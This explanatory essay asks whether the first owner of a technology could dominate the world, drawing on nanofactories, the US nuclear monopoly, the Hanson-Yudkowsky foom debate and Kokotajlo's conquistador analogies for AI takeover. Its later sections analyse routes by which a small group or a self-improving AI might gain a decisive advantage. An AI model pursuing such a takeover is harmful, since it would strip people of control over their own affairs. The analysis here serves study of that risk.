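Hanson, in *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, later separated the idea into steps, each adding an assumption to the one before. Manufacturers first learn to place some atoms precisely, which gives them better computers and sensors. General-purpose plants then replace most specialised ones, and small automated plants in or near homes take over most manufacturing. After that, the plants become so cheap that they usually sit idle, as most home computers do. In the most radical scenario, a plant can copy itself in much less than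 a year.

Hanson expected some companies to become very powerful along the way. Whoever owned the technical standards for home factories might hold a position like that of Intel and Microsoft in personal computers. But self-reproduction was the only capability he warned could give a large and sudden advantage to the first commercial or military power to achieve it.

He thought the size of that advantage would depend on how much production cost just before self-reproducing plants arrived. Suppose these plants could make a missile for $100,000. If the best existing factory needed $1 million, the first owner could afford ten times as many missiles as a rival with the same budget. If cheap general-purpose plants had already cut the cost to $120,000, the first owner could afford only a fifth more. Gradual progress would therefore reduce the first owner's advantage. How suddenly the advantage arrived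 would depend on how quickly the plants could copy themselves, how far ahead the owner was and whether it had designs ready to use.

### From roaming replicators to desktop factories

Drexler himself gave up the idea of tiny free-roaming replicators. In his 2006 letter he wrote that further study had shown them to be needlessly complex and inefficient. He instead favoured factories of desktop size or larger, which would turn simple chemicals into finished products. A ten-kilogram factory might produce ten kilograms of goods in hours or less.

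This change makes an accident much less likely, because a machine on a desk that needs prepared chemicals and a power supply can't spread through a forest. It does less to reassure anyone worried about the first owner, because factories that make their own weight in products every few hours can still double in number as fast as before if those products include the parts for more factories. But the owner would need chemicals and electricity, which rivals might be able to cut off.

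The first models might also be limited. The Foresight Institute's *The first nanofactories* quotes the futurist Michael Anissimov, who expected them to handle few kinds of chemistry, use a lot of electricity and perhaps need cooling. He still thought they would be revolutionary, and that the first model might become one of the most widely distributed unless copying was seriously restricted. In that case, the factory's ability to make copies of itself would help end its owner's monopoly, even though it was also what made the factory powerful.

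Researchers still disagree about whether anyone can build such a factory. Critics include the physicist Richard Jones, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley and the Royal Society. Drexler has replied that they misunderstood his work, according to Open Philanthropy. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed his calculations of error rates, speed and efficiency. According to Drexler's letter, the committee found that such quantities could be calculated in theory but "not predicted with confidence", and it called for experiments. He welcomed this as an informed judgment after years of dismissal, but the review did not settle whether the factory is feasible.

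Drexler noted that researchers could by then design DNA strands that folded into structures of a million atoms, and could make them in a working day. He hoped to use such structures as frameworks for engineered proteins, and so to approach molecular manufacturing through a series of useful steps.

People can easily mistake general progress in nanotechnology for progress towards an assembler. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* does not count carbon nanotubes, folded DNA or scanning tunnelling microscopes as atomically precise manufacturing, because none of them allows programmable manufacturing of objects large enough to see. By that standard, a larger DNA structure or a more precise way of moving single atoms would not show that a general assembler was close. A machine that built a visible object from a design file, with every atom in its intended place, would be much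 better evidence. The first owner's power would depend most on whether the machine could also make its own working parts.

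## Nuclear weapons: the candidate that was tested

Arguments about superintelligence and molecular factories rest on models and guesses, because nobody has built either. Nuclear weapons can be judged on history, because the United States had them to itself for four years. It exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two more in August. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949. During those four years, the United States was also the world's richest country, and the war had barely touched its territory. It should have had an unusually good chance of turning one invention into supremacy.

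The United States gained no such supremacy, but people disagree about why. Sandberg thought the bomb clearly was not a dominant technology, because the United States could not control its development worldwide. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or could have achieved one, and could in theory have used it to create a singleton. On his reading, the bomb might have been dominant if its owner had chosen to use it that way. Judging between these views requires knowing how many bombs there were, what they could have done and what Washington knew about its rival.

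### A very small arsenal

Almost nobody knew the size of the arsenal at the time. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. McMahon, the main author of the law that put American nuclear weapons under civilian control, said that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew.

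The US Department of Energy has since published the totals in *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, gives higher estimates.

| Year | Weapons, official count | Weapons, NRDC estimate | Total explosive power, official (megatons) |
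|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 9.53 |
| 1951 | 438 | 640 | 35.25 |

The official count is probably more reliable, since it comes from the government's own records. But both series show very few weapons until 1948 and a rapid rise after that.

Even the official count overstates what the United States could have dropped at short notice. In the spring of 1947 the country probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) describes a shortage of teams who could assemble them. Technical problems also threatened to close part of the Hanford plant in Washington state, which made the plutonium. Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned the state of the stockpile that year, according to someone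 who was in the room.

Aircraft were scarce too. An early bomb weighed about five tons, and only specially modified B-29s could carry one. The Air Force had 46 of these at the end of the war and 23 in working order at the end of 1946. They could not fly from America to the Soviet Union and back, so they needed bases in countries such as Britain, whose governments would have had to agree. The B-36, which could fly from the United States, was not fully in service until 1951.

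The arsenal was small partly because Washington let it stay small. In August 1945 Army officers expected to have about three bombs a month from the autumn. At that rate the country would have had around 50 by the end of 1946, instead of nine. But the war was over, many of the scientists went home, and Congress and the public wanted to spend less on defence. Growth resumed after Pacific tests in the spring of 1948 proved designs that made better use of scarce plutonium and uranium.

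### What the war plans expected

Military planners wanted far more bombs than they had. In September 1945 the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123, and ideally 466.

The military historian Phillip Meilinger describes the plans that followed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012). The first joint plan, in 1946, called for 196 atomic bombs on 20 Soviet cities. The planners had no reliable information about the stockpile and wrongly assumed plenty of bombs would be available. They also expected to lose up to 35 percent of the bombers. With nine bombs and losses on that scale, about six would have reached their targets.

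The next plan, Pincher, dealt with a Soviet invasion of Western Europe and the Middle East. The planners counted 113 Soviet divisions and 84 from Soviet satellites, against 17 on the Western side. They thought the Red Army would overrun most of the continent and hoped the bomb would eventually stop it. They had too little intelligence about the Soviet Union to choose targets in detail.

Halfmoon, in 1948, was the first of these plans that the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved. Western troops would retreat to the Rhine and then leave through French and Italian ports, as the British had left Dunkirk in 1940. American bombers would begin attacking about two weeks after the invasion. The Allies would later have to land an army and retake Europe, at a date the planners left open.

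In early 1949 the planners expanded Halfmoon into a plan called Trojan. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Trojan assigned 133 bombs to 70 industrial centres, including eight for Moscow and seven for Leningrad. Rocky Flats Facts' *America's Plans for War Against the Soviet Union, 1945-1950* gives the total as 147. Either number far exceeded the 1948 stockpile, but the United States had enough bombs by the end of 1949.

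These plans show that the United States expected to lose most of Europe before it could win anything back. The planners assumed that the Soviet Union would attack first, so the plans don't prove that the United States was too weak to dominate. But an American first attack would not have removed the Soviet divisions, and Stalin could still have responded by marching west.

### The Harmon Report

In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense asked what an atomic offensive would do to the Soviet war effort. Six officers, two each from the Army, the Navy and the Air Force, answered in May 1949 with *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), usually called the Harmon Report. It was the first systematic attempt to estimate both how much such an attack would destroy and how far the destruction would decide the war.

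The committee examined the opening phase of Trojan, about thirty days of attacks on the 70 target areas. It expected the bombing to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The oil industry would suffer most, and high-grade aviation fuel would soon run short. The attacks would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cause another 4 million casualties.

This would have been a catastrophe, but the Soviet Union had recently survived a worse one. It lost about 27 million people and much of its industry in the war against Germany, and still took Berlin.

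Harmon and colleagues concluded that the offensive would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken its leaders' control over the people. They thought the attack would confirm Soviet propaganda to most citizens and make them more willing to fight. Soviet armies could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although shortages of fuel and equipment would gradually slow them down. Moscow would also retaliate with any weapons of mass destruction it had.

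The committee reached these conclusions under instructions to make the generous assumption that every bomb would reach its target, and to leave the bombers' chances to another study. Rocky Flats Facts quotes a later assessment of Offtackle, the plan that raised the number of bombs from Trojan's total to 220. The assessment estimated that 70 to 85 percent of the aircraft carrying bombs would release them in the right area. Hitting 80 percent of the targets would use up a third of the strike force, and the assessment concluded that the Air Force could not carry out the whole programme.

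Even so, the committee thought the bomb was the only way to seriously damage Soviet war production quickly, and that using it early would greatly reduce Allied casualties. The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed, but they called the psychological findings informed opinions on a controversial matter. They also thought such sudden damage would slow Soviet recovery. Their caution was reasonable, because nobody had bombed a country this way before, and Japan had surrendered within days of Nagasaki. But by then Japan had lost its navy and was under blockade, and the Soviet Union had just attacked its army in Manchuria.

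The report also allows a rough guess about earlier years. If damage was proportional to the number of bombs and Trojan used 133, the 50 bombs available in 1948 would have destroyed 11 to 15 percent of Soviet industry, and the nine available in 1946 only 2 to 3 percent. The true figures would probably have been somewhat higher, because planners would have hit the most valuable targets first. Even if they were twice as high, an attack in 1946 would have done much less harm than the German invasion.

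### The Baruch Plan

While the planners were asking for more bombs, American diplomats offered to give them up on certain conditions. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the offer to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He had adapted it from a report by a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and a group of advisers under David Lilienthal.

Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors. It would license harmless uses and send inspectors into every country. A state that broke the rules would face punishment, which no great power could escape by using its Security Council veto. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

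The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with the opposite sequence. All states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. In December the commission approved the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

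Each government wanted the other to take the larger risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own research while the Americans still had bombs. Inspectors would also have seen the factories and railways that American planners were trying to locate. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed with no way to check whether anyone was building a bomb in secret.

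Better terms probably would not have rescued the negotiations. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, within weeks of Hiroshima, and there is little sign that he would have given it up in return for a promise.

Bostrom saw a plan of this kind as the gentler route to a singleton. The United States could have used its small arsenal as a bargaining chip to obtain a world authority with a nuclear monopoly and the power to stop anyone else from building bombs. Such an authority could have found and prevented rival projects, as Sandberg's conditions require. But the United States would not have controlled it, and the first owner's advantage would have become a shared one. The plan also needed the agreement of the state whose bomb it was meant to prevent.

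### How long the monopoly lasted

American estimates of how long the monopoly would last varied widely. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science for the government, warned that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, said it might take as long as twenty. He thought the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and good uranium ore.

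Intelligence analysts were closer to the truth than Groves but still too confident. A CIA memorandum of December 1947, quoted in the left-wing newspaper People's World, called a Soviet bomb before 1953 doubtful and one before 1951 almost impossible. On 20 September 1949 the agency still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb three weeks earlier, and an American aircraft had already collected radioactive dust from the test over the Pacific.

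Spies helped the Soviet Union catch up. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory as part of the British team, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Ted Hall, a young American physicist, did the same. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, supplied cruder sketches. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, preferred a design he knew would work.

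Even with drawings from spies, the Soviet Union had to produce its own plutonium. Soviet geologists and prison labourers had to find and mine uranium, while engineers built reactors and chemical plants in a country still recovering from the war. The physicist Igor Kurchatov had a small reactor running in Moscow by December 1946. His colleagues also had a lighter and more powerful bomb design of their own, which they tested in 1951. The historian David Holloway judges that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without information from spies. The American bombing of Hiroshima had already shown everyone that such a weapon worked.

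Those two or three years could have mattered. According to American Diplomacy, planners in 1947 thought that it would take about 400 atomic bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. The official stockpile passed 400 in 1951. Without the spies, then, the United States might have reached that number while it still had a monopoly. (It might also have built more slowly, because the Soviet test and the Korean War were what persuaded Washington to spend so much more on bombs.)

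### The case for using the monopoly

Some people saw the monopoly as a brief chance to establish a world government. The best known was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War and later led campaigns for nuclear disarmament.

Russell thought an atomic war was very likely once several states had the bomb, and that only a single authority with a monopoly of force could prevent it. In 1946, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he proposed an alliance led by the United States that would press the Soviet Union to join, even at some risk of war. In a speech in December 1947, he said more directly that the alliance should offer Moscow terms and go to war if it refused. He expected Moscow to accept, but thought the world could survive a war if it came soon.

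In a private letter of May 1948, Russell wrote that he expected the Red Army to overrun Western Europe in a preventive war against the Soviet Union, and the region to be left in ruins, but he still thought the war worth fighting. He later denied having supported preventive war, then acknowledged it in a 1959 BBC interview and said he did not regret it. Scholars still disagree about how far he wanted war itself, rather than a threat that would make it unnecessary. The two positions are closer than they sound, because such a threat works only if the other side believes it.

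His argument was also stronger than his later reputation for inconsistency suggests. If an atomic war between two nuclear-armed powers would kill hundreds of millions, then a smaller war to prevent it could be the lesser evil. But the argument required the larger war to be nearly certain, and it has not happened in the eighty years since. It also required the preventive war to end in a stable world government, and the Harmon committee did not expect an atomic offensive to bring about even a surrender.

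Several American generals argued similarly. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes George Kenney, the first head of Strategic Air Command, who worried that a surprise attack would leave the United States too weak to retaliate effectively. He said an American attack would not count as preventive war, "because we are already at war". His successor, Curtis LeMay, wanted to strike once an enemy attack was clearly coming, but said he did not mean attacking Russia tomorrow.

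Truman never adopted a policy of preventive war. He regarded the bomb as a last resort and kept the weapons in civilian custody. Military planners had to wait until September 1948 for an official decision on whether they could plan to use them. Members of his government gave practical and moral reasons for restraint. NSC-68, a policy review they completed in April 1950, warned that an atomic attack alone would probably not make Moscow surrender, and that Soviet forces might still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

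The overconfident intelligence estimates probably made restraint easier. An official who expected a Soviet bomb in 1953 would have seen little reason to start a terrible war in 1948.

### Was the bomb a dominant technology?

The most direct defence of Bostrom's view comes from a participant in the discussion Katja Grace led on his book. He suggested that the United States could have attacked Soviet cities with its first few bombs and built more while the Soviet Union was still recovering. Another participant objected that the Soviet Union had recovered from far greater losses in 1941 and 1942, and that an attack would only have given Stalin a reason to take the rest of Europe.

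The stockpile figures support this objection for the early years. In 1946 the United States lacked the means to use its monopoly decisively. It had nine bombs and about two dozen suitable aircraft, while its plan required 196 bombs.

By the summer of 1949 the United States could have done enormous damage to the Soviet Union, which makes the opposing view more plausible. But the bomb still did not meet Sandberg's requirement of a technology that no other technology could stop. Soviet fighters could shoot down some of the bombers, and Soviet armies could occupy the countries the Americans wanted to protect. The Harmon committee expected the Soviet government to survive and fight on even if every bomb reached its target.

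Detection was another weakness. The United States learned of the first Soviet bomb only after it had exploded, and American planners had limited knowledge of what lay inside the Soviet Union. Bostrom's more violent route to a singleton involves threatening, and if necessary attacking, any industry that might support a rival bomb. But a bomber crew can't attack a plutonium plant without knowing where it is, and a government that has hidden one plant can build another. To be certain there were no hidden plants, the Americans would have needed inspectors throughout the country, and probably an army to protect them.

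The United States' lead lasted years, but for most of that time it had few usable bombs. Although it bombed Hiroshima three weeks after its first test, it took more than three years to build the arsenal that Trojan required, and by then the first Soviet test was only months away.

The Berlin crisis gives some evidence of how much power the nuclear monopoly gave the United States short of war. In June 1948 Stalin cut off the land routes to the western half of the city, although the Americans had the atomic bomb and he did not. Truman responded with an airlift. The bomb may have made Stalin more careful, since he did not shoot down the transport aircraft and lifted the blockade after eleven months. But the United States would not have had to fly coal into a city it was entitled to occupy if the monopoly had given it practically unlimited power.

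Sandberg's conclusion therefore seems right, though his reason for it is incomplete. Washington never tried to stop the Soviet project by force, so the Soviet success alone doesn't show whether force would have failed. American officers' estimates of what an attack would achieve are better evidence, and those officers had strong professional reasons to want the bomb to look effective.

Bostrom's claim that the United States could have *achieved* a decisive advantage is harder to dismiss. A government that had kept producing three bombs a month after Hiroshima would have had about 120 by the end of 1948, more than twice the actual number. If it had also been willing to lose Western Europe for a time and kill millions of people, it might have delayed the Soviet bomb by many years. But that would have required a different government, supported by a different public. It would also have required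 a large army, so the advantage would have come more from American power in general than from one decisive invention. Grace noted that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group would have found it hard to dominate the same way.

### After the monopoly

America's numerical lead was greatest after its monopoly had ended. In 1953 the United States had 1,169 nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had perhaps a tenth as many and few good ways of delivering them to America. An American attack then would have done far more damage than the one planned in Trojan. That year, planners briefed President Eisenhower on options that included preventive war. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he said, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

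Thermonuclear weapons then made such a war much more destructive. These weapons, also called hydrogen bombs, use a fission explosion to set off nuclear fusion, and one can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. The United States tested its first full-scale device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in November 1955. Thermonuclear weapons quickly changed the American arsenal. According to the Department of Energy figures, the number of American weapons rose about sixteenfold between 1953 and 1960, but their total explosive power rose about 280-fold, from 73 megatons to more than 20,000.

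This mattered for dominance because even a small mistake could now be disastrous for an attacker. In 1949 the United States could have survived a handful of Soviet atomic bombs as a functioning country, but it might not have survived ten hydrogen bombs on its ten largest cities. An attacker would therefore have had to destroy nearly all of the other side's weapons before anyone could launch them.

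During the 1960s both countries made this almost impossible by building second-strike forces, which could retaliate after a first attack. They put missiles in submarines that were hard to find and in underground silos that were hard to destroy. If one side had 2,000 warheads and a surprise attack destroyed 95 percent of them, the remaining 100 could still wreck every large city in the attacker's country. An extra thousand warheads would not help the attacker much unless it could also find the submarines, which some writers think AI might make easier.

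The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. The United States then had more than 180 times as many warheads as in 1949, but was less able to dictate to the Soviet Union. Britain, France and China had tested their own bombs by the end of 1964. A growing number of states could destroy much of the world, but none could make the others give up their weapons or obey it.

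## The objection that nothing is developed in isolation

The atomic bomb project was one of the most secret in history, but it grew out of published research. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938 and published the result within weeks. By the end of 1941 Britain, Germany and Japan all had physicists studying whether a bomb was possible. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

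Sandberg expected superintelligence and nanotechnology to have a similar history. If he is right, rivals will already know most of what the first owner knows when its system first works. They will also have learned from early prototypes that something is coming.

### How large must a self-sufficient group be?

Sandberg also argues in his 1998 comment that a small group couldn't stay ahead of everybody else. As knowledge grows, nobody can keep up with all of it, so people specialise. New projects often combine several specialisms, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of fields. Ten fields make 45 pairs, while a hundred make 4,950. A group that wants to stay ahead in everything therefore needs experts in a great many subjects, and if it hires the ones it lacks, it will no longer be small.

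There should therefore be a smallest group that could keep advancing indefinitely without outside help. Sandberg guessed that its size was between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy, which is an enormous range, and he gave no calculation for either end.

The Manhattan Project had about 125,000 workers at its peak. It also relied on refugee physicists from Europe, a team of British scientists and uranium ore from the Belgian Congo. The project made only one product, and the rest of the American economy supplied its workers with food and equipment.

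But Sandberg was asking about a group that gets far ahead in all areas and keeps advancing. A group that wants to rule the world only has to be ahead in whatever decides the conflict, for as long as the conflict lasts, and it can buy everything else until the conflict starts. So the smallest group that could take over may be much smaller than the smallest group that could support itself in isolation.

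### How knowledge gets out

Sandberg thought knowledge would spread mainly through trade and publication. A seller of information still has it after the sale, so both sides can gain. Scientists publish their results, and even people who have contributed nothing can build on them.

He also appealed to comparative advantage, the principle that even a group that is better at everything gains from trade. Suppose an advanced group can make a design in one hour and a component in two, while a backward group needs ten hours for a design and four for a component. For each component it makes, the advanced group gives up two designs, while the backward group gives up only 0.4 of a design. If they trade a component for one design, both gain, and the backward group gets advanced designs.

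Sandberg thought new products were also spreading faster than they used to. When mobile phones first appeared in Sweden, people called them the yuppie's teddy bear, because almost nobody else could afford one. By 1998 a sizeable share of Swedes had one. He expected nanotechnology to spread quickly too, because distributing it would be easy and profitable, though he allowed for some safety and security restrictions.

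Sandberg did not claim that diffusion is always enough to stop a leader from pulling ahead. People with advanced knowledge may trade it mostly with one another, because others have little to offer in return. Whoever benefits early from one invention is also more likely to get the next one early. Sandberg thought that technology for raising intelligence would speed up both growth and diffusion, and he saw no obvious reason to expect one effect to be larger than the other.

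Trade and publication both require the owner's consent. To sell an invention, a company has to let customers use it. A company that wants to rule with the invention can keep it in-house, but then it gives up the income it needs to pay its specialists.

### Dreams of autarky

Hanson's doubts about the genie factory were part of a general criticism in *Dreams of Autarky* (revised 2001), where he argued that futurists expected far too much autarky, or self-sufficiency, in the technologies they imagined.

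Hanson began by noting that until a few centuries ago, most people lived in small groups that produced nearly everything they used. Then people specialised, first within towns, later between regions and finally across the world. Goods now come from distant factories, which use parts from other distant factories. This transport is expensive, but specialists who work near one another become so much better at their work that the gain far exceeds the cost.

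He accepted that growth might suddenly speed up, because it had done so before. By his figures, the world economy doubled roughly every 200,000 years before farming, every thousand years before industry and every fifteen years in the twentieth century. But he doubted that growth would speed up in only one place. Chips, for example, keep improving because a richer world can spend more on designing them. In the past, when regions had little contact with one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

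He therefore doubted that there would be a local singularity, in which a small country or large corporation advances so fast, and at first so quietly, that it can take over everything before anyone stops it.

He pointed out that this requires two things. First, progress in the field must depend only on advances in that field, which a small group of researchers can keep producing at will. Second, great progress in that field alone must be enough for the group to take over the world. He wrote, "The world has not yet seen a technology fitting this description."

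Nuclear weapons were not developed in isolation, because making and delivering them took advances in chemistry, metallurgy and aircraft as well as physics. Computers come closer to being developed in isolation, since engineers use computers to design better computers. But engineers also need better lasers, lenses and chemicals, which other industries supply.

Hanson thought people made this mistake because human minds evolved in small tribes that were self-sufficient. He may be right, but a bias among forecasters doesn't show that any particular forecast is wrong. He also accepted that a high degree of self-sufficiency was physically possible, but doubted that people would choose it, because isolated groups are much less capable than groups that trade.

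A government that cares more about power than wealth might choose differently. North Korea accepted great poverty and isolation while it built nuclear weapons. Even so, it used Soviet training and bought equipment for enriching uranium from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

More thought a lone superintelligence would depend on other people's money and cooperation, and he gave the office computer as an example. Businesses used computers for decades before their productivity clearly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. More expected superintelligence to speed up the economy gradually in the same way, and he predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". However, he thought physical changes might be fast if advanced robotics and nanotechnology arrived before superintelligence.

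The delays More describes would slow rivals down too. If every company needs ten years to reorganise, the company that starts first still finishes first. The delays would help rivals mainly by giving them more time to notice what was happening and copy it.

### A small laboratory or a large country?

Yudkowsky (1999) replied to the first version of Hanson's essay in a mailing-list message headed *Re: Dreams of Autarky*, and the two agreed about more than their reputations suggest. Hanson had remarked that people usually feared a takeover by something as small as a laboratory. Yudkowsky put the minimum size at a small country, a very large laboratory belonging to a major corporation or, more likely, a large country. He thought that if a small laboratory did build the first assembler, more than one large power might get hold of it.

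Hanson (1999) answered "Fair enough" the same day and said he had worked this and other comments into the essay. That left them disagreeing about the last step. Yudkowsky thought that even crude nanotechnology would be enough to conquer most countries if it could slip past their security and set off small explosions in exactly the right places. Hanson said this vastly underestimated a problem that Pinky and the Brain fail to solve in every episode. (They are cartoon laboratory mice who try to take over the world every night.)

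Yudkowsky had made one exception to his minimum, which was that a small laboratory might manage a takeover if AI could already do much of the design work when the assembler arrived. Billy Brown, whom Sandberg (1999) was answering on a mailing list that January, had relied on the same condition. Brown thought that if engineers automated their work well before anyone built an assembler, the first military user of nanotechnology would probably have a lead of a few weeks, which would be enough for overwhelming dominance.

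Automated design would remove much of the reason for Sandberg's minimum, because a small group would no longer have to hire so many experts.

### Can minds share what they learn?

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2008. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It develops a set of tools that help improve one another, keeps the main improvements to itself, and waits until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

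The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who planned in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 his team gave a famous demonstration of the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users.

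Yudkowsky thought the important difference was how quickly a competitor could use what it produced in its next round of work. Engelbart's tools may have saved his engineers time, but they didn't improve the engineers' brains, whereas an AI that rewrote its own code would be improving the system that did the rewriting.

He also argued that such improvements would stay where they were made. In 2008 no programmer could buy ready-made knowledge and add it to a new AI. Two AIs that learned about apples separately would store that knowledge in different forms, even if they ran the same program. AIs with different designs would find it even harder to exchange knowledge. An AI could therefore change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to another AI, and it would not need to buy insights from outside.

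Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many forms and then settle on a few standards. People who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that share enough to use one another's improvements. He thought AI would also need a vast amount of content inherited from people, and he called the idea of getting human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture "pure fantasy".

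Yudkowsky conceded that AIs with a common design might exchange knowledge, that some general insights would be worth selling, and that he would need to revise his conclusion if the field changed drastically. He also agreed with Hanson's list of conditions that narrow a winner's lead, including information leaks and dependence on other firms. Hanson conceded that some innovations had produced extreme winners, such as our form of life, which seems to have wiped out every trace of any other on Earth. He thought farming and industry had produced less inequality mainly because information had become harder to contain.

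Later AI has partly supported both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky had argued that a machine able to do biology research at a human level could also learn many other jobs, and the leading language models are general rather than specialised. Hanson was right that they would need an enormous amount of accumulated human knowledge, since they learned from the writing of millions of people. But he was wrong about the architecture, because developers got remarkably far by training a fairly simple one on mostly raw text.

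The barrier to sharing that Yudkowsky expected has turned out to be low. Most developers use variants of one design, the transformer, and can download and adapt trained models that other companies have published. They can also train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. The companies with the best models now limit sharing mostly by keeping secrets, so whether an improvement spreads depends much more on its owner's choices and security than Yudkowsky expected.

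His further reply does not depend on the barrier. Even if AIs did trade knowledge among themselves, he thought they would still leave people behind, because comparative advantage fails when dealing with the weaker partner takes more effort than it saves. In the earlier example, the advanced group can make a component in two hours, so it will do the work itself if explaining the job and checking the result would take three. Leaving people behind in this way could be a disaster for humanity without making any one owner dominant.

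### Do small differences stay small?

Because of rivals and prototypes, the first owner will probably start with only a small advantage. Hanson noted in his debate with Yudkowsky that the runner-up also tends to be closer behind when there are more rivals. If the competitors' results follow a bell curve, the better of two beats the other by about 1.1 standard deviations on average. The best of ten beats the runner-up by about 0.5, and the best of a hundred by less than 0.4.

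These figures describe only the start, and what happens afterwards depends on who learns from whom. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader starts at level 1.1 and a follower at level 1. In each round, each group makes discoveries worth half its current level, then raises its level by the value of all the discoveries it can use.

| Who learns from whom | Leader's level divided by follower's after five rounds |
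|---|---|
| Each group uses only its own discoveries | 1.10 |
| Each group uses both groups' discoveries | 1.003 |
| The leader uses both, and the follower uses only its own | 2.8 |

The gap between the groups nearly disappears if both share everything, and stays the same in proportion if both keep everything secret. The leader pulls far ahead only when it learns from the other group without sharing its own knowledge. One of Hanson's readers raised this possibility as an objection to *Dreams of Autarky*. He worried less about isolated groups than about companies that take what they need from the rest of the world and keep some of what they build with it to themselves.

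Leaks limit the leader's advantage. In this example, it levels off at about 3.2 times if the follower learns a tenth of what the leader discovers, and at ten times if the follower learns a hundredth. The limit is one divided by the square root of the share that leaks. The example exaggerates the leader's advantage in one way, because followers often rediscover things the leader already knows. But it also leaves out Yudkowsky's main concern, which is that if each discovery made the next one easier, the leader could get far ahead before leaks helped the follower catch up.

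The claim that nothing is developed in isolation is a good reason to doubt that a technology's first owner will start with a large advantage. It is a weaker reason to think the advantage will stay small, because a leader can get supplies and ideas from the whole world while others learn very little from it.

### What the conquests show

Isolation has helped small groups conquer much larger ones. Europe and the Americas had almost no contact for more than ten thousand years before 1492, so steel, horses and gunpowder had not spread to the Aztecs or the Incas. Kokotajlo has since added Afonso de Albuquerque to Cortés and Pizarro as a precedent for a takeover by AI. Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515, which gave him control of much of the shipping in the Indian Ocean.

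In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo thinks a modest advantage in technology can be enough for a military takeover if the attackers are also better at strategy and diplomacy. He criticizes the "simplistic model" in which a conqueror needs more power than everyone else combined. The Portuguese had spent a century sailing around Africa and seizing ports, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés, while their opponents had never faced such an enemy.

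The objection about disease applies to both conquests in the Americas. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital in 1520, before the final siege. It had probably killed the Inca emperor a few years before Pizarro's conquest, and his sons then fought a civil war over the succession. Kokotajlo answers that even a 90 percent loss of strength would not explain the result. If an empire had 10,000 times the strength of the Spanish on paper, such a loss would still have left it with 1,000 times their strength.

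But a state that loses most of its people may also lose its chain of command, its harvests and its ability to raise an army. By the same calculation, if the empire's strength fell by 99.9 percent, it would be only ten times as strong as the Spanish. Kokotajlo's better reply is that Albuquerque had no epidemic to help him.

Local allies are a larger problem for the comparison. They made up about 98 percent of Cortés's army, so one could equally say that the Tlaxcalans and other local enemies overthrew the Aztecs with Spanish help. Similarly, Robert Clive of the East India Company won control of Bengal in 1757 by persuading Mir Jafar, who commanded much of the opposing army, to change sides. These cases show that a small group can end up in charge of a large coalition, which is worrying, but the coalition's members had to believe they would benefit.

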